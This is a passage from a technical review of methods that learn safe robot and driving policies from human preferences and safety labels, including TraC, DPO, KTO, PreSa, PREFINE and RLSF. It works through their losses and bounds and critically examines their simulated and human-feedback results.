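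Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. But the regret model assumes that judges can recognise a good decision and give no credit for luck. Someone who doesn't know how much distance a drone needs to stop may miss a dangerous approach.

To use this model directly, one would have to know the best policy in order to calculate the advantages. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the problem with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour. In the variant that TraC uses, the objective instead has a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The best policy then chooses each action with probability

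$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} .$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ include the penalty, and advantages can be positive. The discounted sum of advantages over a run is exactly the score $\psi$, and the regret model becomes

$$P(\tau_1\text{ is preferred to }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\psi(\tau_1)-\psi(\tau_2)\big).$$

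This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores that come from the policy itself. One can train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In the example above, the scores of 0.22 and -0.18 differ by 0.40, so the first run is preferred with probability 0.60.

TraC applies the sigmoid to a single run's score instead of the difference between two scores. As with the safety labels in Safe RLHF, each label then works like a comparison with an imaginary borderline run, which in TraC has a score of 0.

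Hejna and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model. With limited data, it can learn a policy that mostly takes actions absent from the data. Suppose a state allows three actions, the data compare only the first two, and each wins half the time. A policy that gives those two actions a probability of 0.5 each fits the data perfectly, but so does one that gives them 0.1 each and the untried third action 0.8. To address this, Hejna and colleagues reduce the losing segment's weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to recorded actions.

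Hejna and colleagues used simulated judges for most of their tests. On five of six robot-arm tasks, their method beat the other offline methods tested when it learned from sparse comparisons and direct state measurements. With 100 or 500 real human comparisons, the results were mixed. On one walking dataset, it scored 48.3, against 76.6 for a method that learns a reward model. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the dataset's single annotator followed a fixed set of rules that did not match the regret model.

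### DPO and KTO

Two common methods for training language models use the same kind of score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) learns from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Hejna and colleagues show that it is a special case of their method in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), learns from responses labelled individually as "desirable" or "undesirable". *MR-Align* (2025) applies it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

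The table gives the loss for a preferred or desirable example, without the weights. In a comparison, $\psi_1$ corresponds to the winner and $\psi_2$ to the loser.

| Method | Feedback | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Preference Learning, with a reference policy | Which of two segments is better | $-\log\sigma(\psi_1-\psi_2)$ |
| DPO | Which of two responses is better | $-\log\sigma(\psi_1-\psi_2)$ |
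| TraC | Whether a run is desirable | $-\log\sigma(\psi)$ |
| KTO | Whether a response is desirable | $1-\sigma(\psi-z)$ |

KTO is the method most similar to TraC, and Gong and colleagues adapted their rule for $\eta$ from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually recommend a ratio between 1 and 1.5, which slightly favours desirable examples, but suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic text. TraC's values of 0.25 and 0.5 follow the latter advice. The reweighting can compensate for large imbalances. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples, and KTO still outperformed DPO.

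The two losses differ in their cut-offs. TraC's is fixed at 0, while KTO subtracts a reference point $z$, which estimates the average score of the policy's own responses. If training raises the scores of good and bad responses alike, $z$ rises too and KTO's loss does not improve. Gong and colleagues later applied KTO's moving reference point to control tasks.

TraC and KTO also treat difficult examples differently. If an undesirable run has a score of 4, meaning the policy strongly favours it, TraC pushes against it with a strength of 0.98. KTO, with $z=0$, pushes with a strength of 0.02, because its loss is nearly flat for examples that it gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because such examples may be mislabelled. When the labels come from a known cost function, as in TraC's experiments, a badly misjudged unsafe run is more likely to be a real danger,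 so TraC's approach seems better, though it could be worse when the labels come from careless annotators.

Both of KTO's choices helped on language tasks. Removing the reference point lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 53.5 to 49.5, and switching to a logarithmic loss like TraC's lowered it to 42.5. These tests measured reasoning ability, so they are weak evidence of which loss would produce a safer robot.

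### Where the link stops

Gong and colleagues present the connection to human feedback as theoretical support for TraC. The connection explains why the score is sensible, but the proof for Contrastive Preference Learning doesn't carry over, because it requires comparisons that follow the regret model. TraC's labels come from a rule about total cost and reward, which doesn't fit that model exactly. For example, if the cost threshold is 25, one more unsafe step is acceptable after 5 earlier ones but not after 25. The advantage depends only on the current state and action, so it can't reflect this difference unless the state includes a count of past violations, which it usually doesn't.

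The cut-off is another difficulty. As in Safe RLHF, labels on individual examples require a zero point, which comparisons don't need. TraC's zero is well defined because action probabilities must sum to one, so a constant can't be added to every score. But a score of zero means that a run is as likely under the new policy as under the reference, which has no fixed relation to the cost threshold.

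As a result, the "probability of being desirable" is not a reliable probability. Where all the recorded runs in part of a task are desirable, the reference policy already imitates them as closely as it can, so the new policy cannot do much better. The runs' scores then stay near 0 and their probabilities near one half, even though all of them are desirable.

The score also can't be used to check whether the finished policy is safe, because the average score of a policy's own runs can never be negative. With squared distances, for example, the policy's own action is at distance zero from itself, so the reference can't be closer to it. A policy that drove into a wall would still classify its own behaviour as desirable on average. Checking safety requires measuring the cost of the policy's runs, as Gong and colleagues did in simulation.

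The threshold affects training only through the labels, so changing it means sorting the runs again and training a new policy. TraC has no cost model, so nobody can inspect what it has learned about danger separately from what it has learned about reward.

### Results on 38 tasks

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three thresholds and three random seeds for each. The most informative comparison is with behaviour cloning on the safe runs alone, which also needs no multiplier. The table gives mean normalised rewards and costs, and the number of tasks on which each method met the limit.

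| Simulator | Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | TraC | 0.40 | 0.92 | 17 of 21 |
| | Imitating safe runs | 0.34 | 0.75 | 17 of 21 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | TraC | 0.61 | 0.52 | 8 of 8 |
| | Imitating safe runs | 0.52 | 0.82 | 6 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | TraC | 0.53 | 0.55 | 9 of 9 |
| | Imitating safe runs | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8 of 9 |

(The Bullet Safety Gym cost is 0.55 in the paper's task-by-task results.) TraC stayed within the limit on 34 tasks and imitation did on 31, so TraC's advantage in safety is modest. Its gain in reward is larger, especially in MetaDrive, where reward nearly tripled.

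TraC's normalised cost averaged 0.92 on Safety Gymnasium, but it exceeded the limit on four tasks: 1.85 and 2.33 on the two where a car circles an area, 2.50 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and 3.21 for a swimming one. Imitating safe runs also failed on three of these four, but it kept HalfCheetah's cost at 0.54. On two tasks where a car has to press buttons, TraC met the limit but the policy wasn't useful, because its rewards were slightly below zero, lower than in any run in the data.

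The figure for each task is an average over the three thresholds, so a task can count as safe despite a violation at one of them. For example, normalised costs of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5 would average 0.9 and pass. Several of TraC's passing scores were close to the limit, including 0.98 for a hopping robot.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning what to avoid. The imitation baseline copied all safe runs, while TraC favoured those with high reward. A baseline that imitated only TraC's desirable runs would separate the effect of this preference from that of learning what to avoid, but the comparison did not include one. Gong and colleagues did run TraC with only one of its two sets on three tasks, and found that using both sets worked best. Desirable runs alone gave high rewards and fairly low costs. Undesirable runs alone gave very low rewards and sometimes very high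 costs, because a policy trained only on what to avoid has no examples of what to do instead.

The reference policy matters too, though perhaps mostly as a starting point. When Gong and colleagues skipped the initial imitation stage in Bullet Safety Gym, the mean reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the mean cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. When they instead replaced the reference in the score with a constant, the reward did not change but the cost rose to 0.99. They attribute this rise to the policy drifting away from the recorded data. Nearly all of it came from one task, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, where the cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73. On the other seven tasks the average cost was 0.45 with either reference. Since a constant reference also moves the score's zero, this suggests that the exact cut-off makes little difference on many tasks.

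### PREFINE: turning labelled runs into pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but recorded runs of a robot rarely pass through exactly the same state twice. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that imitates high-reward runs, whether or not they were safe, and use 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones to make it safer. To form pairs, they sample a second action from the current policy at each recorded state. They treat the recorded action as better than the sampled one if it came from a safe run, and as worse if it came from an unsafe run. They then apply the DPO loss to each pair and add a term that rewards imitation of the safe runs.

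These pairs contain less information than human comparisons would, because the only judgement behind them is one label per run. KTO uses the average score of an action sampled from the policy as its reference point. PREFINE uses the sampled action as its cut-off, so it resembles KTO more closely than its use of DPO suggests.

Many of the pairs are wrong, because a sampled action may be safer than the recorded action from a safe run. Verma and colleagues found that the share of contradictory pairs fell during training from about 70% to 62% for HalfCheetah and from 54% to 38% for a walking robot. Taking the second action from the most similar state in the opposite set of runs produced even more contradictions. The imitation term keeps these errors from ruining the policy. Without it, costs fell further but reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

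Verma and colleagues tested the method on 12 DSRL tasks, again with labels from known costs. It met the cost limit on 11 of them and missed it on a circling task, with a normalised cost of 1.23. Average reward over the 12 tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.65, a loss they describe as minimal. Some tasks did lose little or no reward. For example, a four-legged robot kept its reward of 0.93 while its cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13.

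The PREFINE paper does not compare its method with TraC, on the grounds that TraC rebalances its data by relabelling runs and asking for more judgements. TraC does neither; it sorts a fixed dataset once. On two of the tasks where TraC failed, PREFINE's costs were much lower, at 0.15 for HalfCheetah and 0.36 for the swimming robot. This is only weak evidence that pairs work better than single labels, because the two papers used different datasets and settings.

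Researchers on self-driving cars build their training sets in similar ways. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the quarter of candidate paths closest to an expert's and counts those above a reward threshold as desirable, so its labels also come from a formula. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative called TakeAD, which builds its pairs from moments when an expert takes over from the car. These takeovers reflect human judgement and require no cost function, although cautious drivers will sometimes take over when they don't need to.

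## PreSa, which takes preferences for reward and labels for safety

In TraC, each run has a single label, desirable or undesirable, that combines safety with success. PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment) separates the two. People compare two segments and say which does the task better, and they also label each segment safe or unsafe. Unlike the annotators for Safe RLHF, they don't have to say which of two segments is more dangerous. Gong and colleagues presented PreSa in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

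After an imitation stage like TraC's, PreSa trains the policy directly on the comparisons and labels, without a reward model or a cost model. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in predicted reward and cost add up over a run and mislead the policy. A robot takes hundreds of actions per run, whereas Safe RLHF treats a whole response as one action, so an error in the response's predicted cost affects one decision.

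### Joining the two kinds of feedback

Both parts of the objective use TraC's score $\psi$, which is high when the new policy makes a segment's actions more probable than the reference policy does. For comparisons, PreSa uses the loss from Contrastive Preference Learning, $-\log\sigma(\psi_1-\psi_2)$, where segment 1 is the winner. For labels, let $y$ be $+1$ for a safe segment and $-1$ for an unsafe one. The safety loss is the average over segments of

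$$w\,\big[\,1-\sigma\big(y\,(\psi-z)\big)\big].$$

This is essentially KTO's loss applied to robot behaviour. The reference point $z$ is the average score of all recorded segments, both safe and unsafe. If $z$ is 0.5, a segment with a score of 1.5 has a loss before weighting of $1-\sigma(1)=0.27$ if it is safe and 0.73 if it is unsafe. As in KTO, raising every score equally does not lower the loss. When Gong and colleagues removed the reference point, the mean normalised cost on the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks rose from 0.81 to 1.93.

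The weight $w$ depends only on the label, and $\eta$ again sets the ratio between the total weights of safe and unsafe segments. Unsafe segments sometimes outnumber safe ones. In BallRun, a task in which a ball runs forward, the strictest cost threshold gave 4,045 safe segments and 15,955 unsafe ones. With $\eta=0.1$, the value for Bullet Safety Gym, each unsafe segment still counted about 2.5 times as much as a safe one. On four tasks, removing the weights raised the mean cost from 0.29 to 3.72 and cut the reward from 0.28 to 0.02.

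One can read $\sigma(y(\psi-z))$ as the probability that the policy, used as a classifier, gives to the correct label. PreSa turns this into a constraint. Leaving out the weights, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\psi_1-\psi_2)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(y(\psi-z)\big)\big]\ge\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is 0.95 in Bullet Safety Gym and 0.9 in Safety Gymnasium. The Lagrangian joins the two parts:

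$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\nu\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\psi_1-\psi_2)\big]+\nu\,\Big(\delta-\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(y(\psi-z)\big)\big]\Big).$$

As in a CMDP, the multiplier $\nu$ rises while the policy breaks the constraint. It matters most for segments that are both fast and dangerous. The first term makes the actions in such a segment more probable because the segment wins its comparison, while the unsafe label makes them less probable, and $\nu$ determines which effect is stronger.

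Gong and colleagues define an acceptable policy as one that predicts every segment's label with probability at least $\delta$, but the problem they solve constrains only the average probability. With 20,000 segments and $\delta=0.95$, a policy could meet this constraint while being almost certainly wrong about 1,000 segments, if it were almost certainly right about the rest. $\delta$ sets how well the policy must classify recorded segments. It does not limit cost, and the cost threshold enters the problem only through the labels.

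### What the generalisation bound covers

Gong and colleagues' bound compares $\hat F$, the average probability of the correct label on the $N$ labelled segments, with $F$, the same average on new segments from the same source. With probability at least $1-\tau$, every policy in the class they consider satisfies

$$\big|F-\hat F\big|\ \le\ 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}} .$$

At 95% confidence, $\tau$ is 0.05, so for 10,000 independent segments the second term is $\sqrt{\ln 40/20{,}000}$, or about 0.014. If the average probability on the data is 0.95, the average on new segments would be between about 0.936 and 0.964, counting this term alone.

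The first term, the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$, measures how well the class of policies can match random signs attached to the segments. Gong and colleagues do not calculate it. For outputs between 0 and 1 it can be as high as 0.5, and the bound then allows a difference of 1, which rules nothing out. They say the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but the lemma shows this only for the second term.

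The segments are also not independent evidence about new runs, because segments from the same run resemble one another. The experiments draw 20,000 segments per task from collections that average about 2,000 runs, or roughly ten segments per run. Counting runs instead of segments gives a sampling term of about 0.03, which is still small.

The bound does not support Gong and colleagues' conclusion that the policy will stay safe, mainly because a deployed policy produces its own segments. Suppose every recorded unsafe drive left the road on the right. A policy could learn to steer left and correctly classify both the recorded segments and new ones from the same drivers. The bound would hold, but the car could still hit a wall on the left that no recorded drive had come near.

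The experiments fit this objection. In AntCircle, a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, PreSa's normalised cost was 3.67 with 100 pairs of segments and 3.78 with 10,000. The policy became no safer, although the sampling term fell by a factor of ten.

### Results with simulated feedback

For the main experiments, Gong and colleagues generated feedback from the 38 DSRL datasets. In each comparison, they marked the segment with more recorded reward as preferred, and they labeled segments safe or unsafe by their true cost. They scaled the cost limit to the segment's length, so a limit of 40 for a full run becomes 10 for a quarter of a run. This is stricter than the original limit, because a segment from a safe run can be labeled unsafe if all of the run's violations fall within it.

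The table compares PreSa with a policy that imitates only the safe segments and with an adapted version of Safe RLHF. The adapted version trains reward and cost models and passes their predictions to an existing offline method, the Constrained Decision Transformer. Rewards and costs are means of normalised values, and a rounded cost of 1.0 counts as within the limit.

| Simulator | Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
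|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | PreSa | 0.25 | 1.23 | 15 of 21 |
| | Imitating safe segments | 0.38 | 1.34 | 10 of 21 |
| | Adapted Safe RLHF | 0.32 | 1.70 | 8 of 21 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | PreSa | 0.41 | 0.81 | 7 of 8 |
| | Imitating safe segments | 0.53 | 2.11 | 2 of 8 |
| | Adapted Safe RLHF | 0.59 | 1.49 | 2 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | PreSa | 0.32 | 0.51 | 9 of 9 |
| | Imitating safe segments | 0.10 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
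| | Adapted Safe RLHF | 0.37 | 1.25 | 2 of 9 |

PreSa met the cost limit on 31 tasks, compared with 21 and 12 for the other two methods. Imitating whole safe runs, which requires the true cost of each run, also met it on 31, so PreSa did about as well on safety with less information. However, PreSa's reward was usually lower. On a task where a ball had to circle an area, PreSa had a reward of 0.22 at a cost of 0.03, far below the limit, while imitating safe runs had a reward of 0.52 at a cost of 0.65, which was still within the limit. MetaDrive was the exception, with a mean reward of 0.32 for PreSa and 0.18 for imitating safe runs.

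The main text shows 17 tasks that Gong and colleagues call representative. PreSa fails on three of them: CarButton1 (1.87) and CarButton2 (1.27), where a car presses buttons, and SwimmerVelocity (1.96), where a swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. The four worst failures appear only in the appendix: the hopping robot (5.89), HalfCheetah (4.11), AntCircle (3.78) and a car that circles an area (2.86). The mean cost is 0.78 on the ten Safety Gymnasium tasks in the main text but 1.23 on all 21, which is over the limit.

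For the hopping robot and HalfCheetah, imitating the safe segments was both safer and more rewarding than PreSa. On HalfCheetah, imitation had a reward of 0.92 and a cost of 0.54, while PreSa had a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 4.11. In these tasks a robot earns reward for moving fast but incurs cost for moving too fast, so the behaviour preferred in the comparisons is often the behaviour labelled unsafe. This may explain PreSa's failures, though it stayed safe on a four-legged robot with a similar speed limit, with a cost of 0.27.

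Raising $\delta$ made the policies safer. On BallRun, the cost fell from 1.94 at $\delta=0.55$ to 0.43 at 0.65 and 0.09 at 0.95, while the reward fell from 0.35 to 0.19. Other tasks responded less smoothly. The cost for a running drone was still 2.63 at $\delta=0.85$ but fell to 0.33 at 0.95, and the cost on AntCircle stayed above the limit at every value tested. Over all eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, only $\delta=0.95$ brought the mean cost below 1 among the values tested.

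Likewise, for $\eta$ and for each of the two temperatures that scale the scores, only the chosen value kept the mean cost in Bullet Safety Gym within the limit. These results suggest that PreSa needs careful tuning, although Gong and colleagues describe it as generally robust to these settings. In simulation, a developer can tune against the true cost, but one who has only human judgements would have to have people watch and judge the runs of each candidate policy.

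Tests with deliberate errors in the feedback show that the safety labels mainly affect cost and the comparisons mainly affect reward. When Gong and colleagues flipped 30% of the safety labels, the cost on BallRun rose from 0.09 to 1.49. When they flipped 30% of the comparisons instead, the cost was 0.06. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, flipping 30% of the comparisons cut the reward from 0.54 to 0.18 and also lowered the cost.

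Gong and colleagues tried removing every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, so that no comparison would reward dangerous behaviour. Mean reward in Bullet Safety Gym fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and mean cost rose to 1.77. Unsafe segments apparently contain much of the information about how to do the task.

### Two driving tasks with human judges

Gong and colleagues also collected real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. The car had to reach its goal quickly without colliding. People judged each pair of segments in three passes, with the order shuffled each time. They said which segment did the task better, labelled each one for safety, and gave an overall preference based on both performance and safety. Human evaluators then watched runs of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy.

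| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning on overall preferences | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% | 63% |

PreSa also scored highest on task completion. The evaluators' relative scores averaged 1.0 for PreSa, 0.91 for overall preferences and 0.87 for Safe RLHF.

The study is small. Gong and colleagues report 10 runs per method across three random seeds and do not give the number of labellers or evaluators. If they did 10 runs per seed, or 30 per task, PreSa drove safely in about 51 of 60 runs across the two tasks, and the policy trained on overall preferences did so in about 46. Chance could easily produce a difference of five runs. The gap between PreSa and Safe RLHF is about 13 runs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

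The comparison also does not isolate the effect of asking about safety separately. For each pair of segments, PreSa learned from one comparison and two labels, while the other policy learned from one comparison, so PreSa may have done better simply because it had more feedback. A fairer test would train the other policy on extra overall preferences that took people as long to produce as the labels.

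### Is a separate safety question necessary?

Sometimes nobody can ask it, because the preferences already exist and the people who gave them had different aims. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tried to recover safety from such data. They assume that each person $z$ judges behaviour by a reward with two parts,

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

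The first part differs from person to person, for instance because people want the robot to go to different places. The second part is the same for everyone and gives a penalty of $-K$ for any unsafe action. If $K$ exceeds $2L$ times the largest possible user reward per step, where $L$ is the number of steps, then everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from the crowd would then rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

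Their experiments don't meet this condition. In one task the user reward is at most 1 per step and people compare segments of 64 steps, so the theorem requires a penalty above 128. Lin and Brown used 10, because larger penalties made it harder for their programs to explore. With that penalty, a segment that does the task perfectly but breaks the rule once has a total reward of 54, more than a safe segment that scores 40. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and longer violations incur the penalty many times.

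Even if a model ranks safety correctly, its learned reward also reflects the crowd's other aims. If most people wanted the robot to go slowly, adding that reward to a new task's reward will slow the robot down there too. Lin and Brown therefore reuse behaviour instead of reward. An encoder network takes 16 comparisons from one person and summarises that person's aim in a few numbers. Given this summary, a low-level policy learns to behave as that person would like. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses which summary to give the low-level policy at each step, maximising only the new task's reward. If every available behaviour is safe, any mixture of them should be safe.

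The PreSa paper tested two versions of the method on six simulated tasks. They had 3% and 2% of the cost of a policy that ignored safety, and earned 93% and 92% of the reward of a method that knew the true safety rule. A baseline that learned from comparisons about safety alone had 1% of the cost and earned 104% of the reward. Separate safety feedback therefore still helped, mainly with reward. The baseline's advantage in cost came largely from one task, in which a ball had to reach a target among hazards.

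The new method still worked well when one aim supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, with mean reward falling by at most 0.02. Flipped comparisons and fewer comparisons per person both harmed safety much more than task performance. When a person chooses the less dangerous of two unsafe runs, an encoder with too few comparisons from that person may treat the chosen run as their aim.

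All of these preferences came from formulas that contained the shared penalty, so the experiments could not test whether real people agree about safety. If people agree on the cost but tolerate different amounts of it, their consensus is only as strict as the most permissive person's limit. For example, if one person accepts a total cost of 10 and another accepts 40, they agree only that runs above 40 are unacceptable. Mixing behaviours can also break a limit on total cost. In Lin and Brown's example, two behaviours each incur a cost of 1, one at the first step and the other at the second. Both meet a limit of 1, but a policy that switches between them can incur 2.

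Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, instead ask each person to give a reason along with their preference. The researchers first train a world model, a learned simulator, on recordings of a car-racing game. Someone drives in this simulator for about five minutes and deliberately makes mistakes. Annotators then see pairs of short clips from these drives and say whether each clip is safe. They say which clip they prefer only if they judge both safe.

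The answers become a single target for the probability that the first clip is better. If only the first clip is safe, the target is 1. If both are safe and the annotator prefers the first, it is 0.75. If both are unsafe, or equally good, it is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.75 fits best when the two clips' total rewards differ by $\ln 3$, about 1.1. With a target of 1, no finite difference fits best, so training keeps increasing the difference. The reward model therefore learns larger differences for safety than for speed. A planner uses the reward model to choose the car's actions.

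Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such reward models prioritise safety. The proof shows that safety answers have twice as much influence on a model that does not yet favour either drive, with an error of 0.5 instead of 0.25. It does not show that the trained model will rank every safe drive above every unsafe one. The method also sets no limit on unsafe behaviour. It only lowers the reward for it, by an amount that depends on the weights in the targets.

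After 500 queries, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences ($p=0.0036$), including when annotators could also call two clips equal ($p=0.0215$). It slowed down for bends and scored significantly lower than the car trained on plain preferences with ties allowed. When trained on a second annotator's answers, the car stayed off the grass completely in 10 test drives. Among the clips that neither annotator skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and about 23% of pairs with two safe clips.

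The method tolerated errors about speed much better than errors about safety. With 60% of the answers about safe pairs corrupted, the car still stayed almost entirely on the road. Corrupting up to 10% of the answers about unsafe clips did limited damage, but performance collapsed after 15%.

In a harder version of the game, annotators could name grass, potholes or other cars as the reason, and each reason had its own weight. Lowering the pothole weight slightly below the grass weight kept the car on the road but made it hit more potholes. Lowering the weight for collisions with cars also made it hit more potholes, because collisions pushed the car into them.

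The safety questions added only four to seven minutes over 500 pairs. Annotators needed 7.9 seconds per pair with them and 7.1 to 7.4 seconds without. These figures come from a simple game in which danger is easy to see, and judging a real robot could take longer. Still, with so little time added, a developer about to collect new feedback has little reason to leave the safety questions out. Lin and Brown's method is more useful for preferences that people have already given.

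## RLSF and TraCeS, which turn one verdict on a run into a cost for each step

TraC and PreSa apply each label to a whole run or segment and don't identify which step made it unsafe. The usual methods for solving a CMDP need a cost for every step. When people give a single verdict on a long run, these costs have to come from credit assignment, or dividing the blame among the steps.

Two methods developed largely at Singapore Management University learn a cost for each step from such verdicts. Chirra and colleagues published RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback) in 2024, and Low and colleagues presented TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) at ICML in 2026. In both, the policy acts in a simulator, an evaluator labels some of its runs, and a network learns step costs from the labels. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with an adjustable multiplier, then uses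 these costs to improve the policy, and the cycle repeats. The labels come after the policy has acted, so neither method prevents unsafe runs during training.

### How much one verdict tells

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, calculated how much harder learning becomes as feedback gets coarser. They studied rewards instead of costs, but the credit problem is the same. They divided a run of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. At the end of each segment, the program received either the sum of its rewards, with some noise, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The probability of a thumbs-up is the sigmoid of the sum.

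Their measure of difficulty is the total reward that the program loses while it is still learning. If it receives sums, the number of segments makes almost no difference. If it receives thumbs, the loss grows in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. Suppose $H\,r_{\max}$ is 20. The factor is about 22,000 with one verdict per run and about 12 with four. Du and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

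This happens because the sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero. Segments with totals of 10 and 15 get a thumbs-up with probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.9999997, so the verdicts almost never distinguish them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same exponential factor in problems with very many states. They also let the program cut runs at any point it chose, and their bound was lowest when the segments were equal. This bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so cutting a drive at each junction might still help.

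Real safety verdicts don't necessarily follow a sigmoid, so the exact factor may not apply to them. But verdicts that are nearly all the same are uninformative under any model. Chirra and colleagues ran into this problem in a driving simulator, where an untrained policy drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe.

### RLSF: every step inherits the label

RLSF assumes that each step is either safe or unsafe in itself, with a cost of 0 or 1, and that the developer knows the threshold. The evaluator watches a run and labels each segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. If the network gives step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being safe, the probability that the segment is safe is $\prod_t p_t$.

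The obvious way to train the network is with the cross-entropy loss on this product. For an unsafe segment, that loss is $-\log(1-\prod_t p_t)$. But the product collapses on long segments. Even if every step has a probability of 0.99, the product over 1,000 steps is 0.00004. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss on whole runs, the gradients either exploded or vanished. They replaced it with

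$$-\sum_t \log(1-p_t),$$

which is the loss one would get by labelling every step in the segment unsafe.

Many of those labels are wrong. Chirra and colleagues explain in their presentation slides why the network can learn from them anyway: a safe step will appear in both safe and unsafe segments, while an unsafe step only ever appears in unsafe ones. If a step appears $g$ times in safe segments and $b$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its probability of being safe is

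$$p^*=\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half. A step with 30 safe appearances and 20 unsafe ones has $p^*=0.6$, so its cost is 0. If the counts were reversed, $p^*$ would be 0.4 and the cost would be 1.

Chirra and colleagues prove that this loss is never smaller than the original, so a low value would guarantee a good fit. This is of limited use, because the new loss cannot get low while unsafe segments contain many safe steps. Suppose the network gives the two steps of an unsafe segment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being safe. The original loss is only 0.20, since the second step's low probability already explains the label. The new loss is 2.53, because it also penalises the high probability for the first step.

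The inferred costs can be wrong only by overestimating the cost of a safe step, because a truly unsafe step has $g=0$ and always gets a cost of 1. The inferred cost of a policy is therefore at least its true cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the inferred cost also meets it on the true cost. This requires that the labels contain no mistakes, that the network finds the best estimate exactly, and that the labelled data include every step the policy might take. The last condition is hard to meet for a robot with continuous movements.

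The method can also be far too cautious. According to the slides, it assumes that each safe state gets a "safe" label at least once, but the cut-off at one half requires more than that. Suppose people label 100 whole runs, 70 of them as unsafe, and every run begins with the same state and action. That first step has $p^*=0.3$, so RLSF gives it a cost of 1 even though nothing has happened yet. Chirra and colleagues suggest raising the threshold, which improved results on a task where a car circles an area. But nobody knows in advance how much to raise it, and if it is raised too far, the guarantee no longer holds.

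If RLSF overestimates the cost of a region, the policy avoids it and never collects the labels that would correct the error. An underestimate can be corrected, because the policy visits the region and gets new labels. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason policies became overly conservative when RLSF kept only the most recent 100,000 steps of feedback.

### Where RLSF needed a label for every step

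Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF with a script that labeled runs using the true cost. On seven tasks, the script gave one label per run of 500 or 1,000 steps, and the limit was zero violations. On Walker2d, where a two-legged robot must not walk too fast, the policy broke the rule on 0.05% of steps and earned a reward of 2,783, compared with 2,947 for the best run of a method that knew the cost. On Point Circle, the policy broke the rule on 1.9% of steps, or nine or ten steps in a run of 500.

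On the other seven tasks, the script labelled every step. Three were the driving tasks. In the other four, a robot had to reach a goal or push a box past small obstacles, and its contact with them was too brief for RLSF to locate from longer segments. For one task, the script labelled about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps, which is more than any team of people would label. RLSF did not solve the credit problem on these tasks, because it was given a label for each step.

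Developers can, however, reuse a learned cost. Chirra and colleagues used data from a simple point-shaped robot to learn a cost for leaving a permitted zone, based only on the sensor readings that describe the surroundings. They then trained a four-legged robot with that cost, without any new labels. The four-legged robot broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when they trained it on the true cost, but its reward was also lower, at 2.00 compared with 2.69.

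### TraCeS: the verdict as a product of factors

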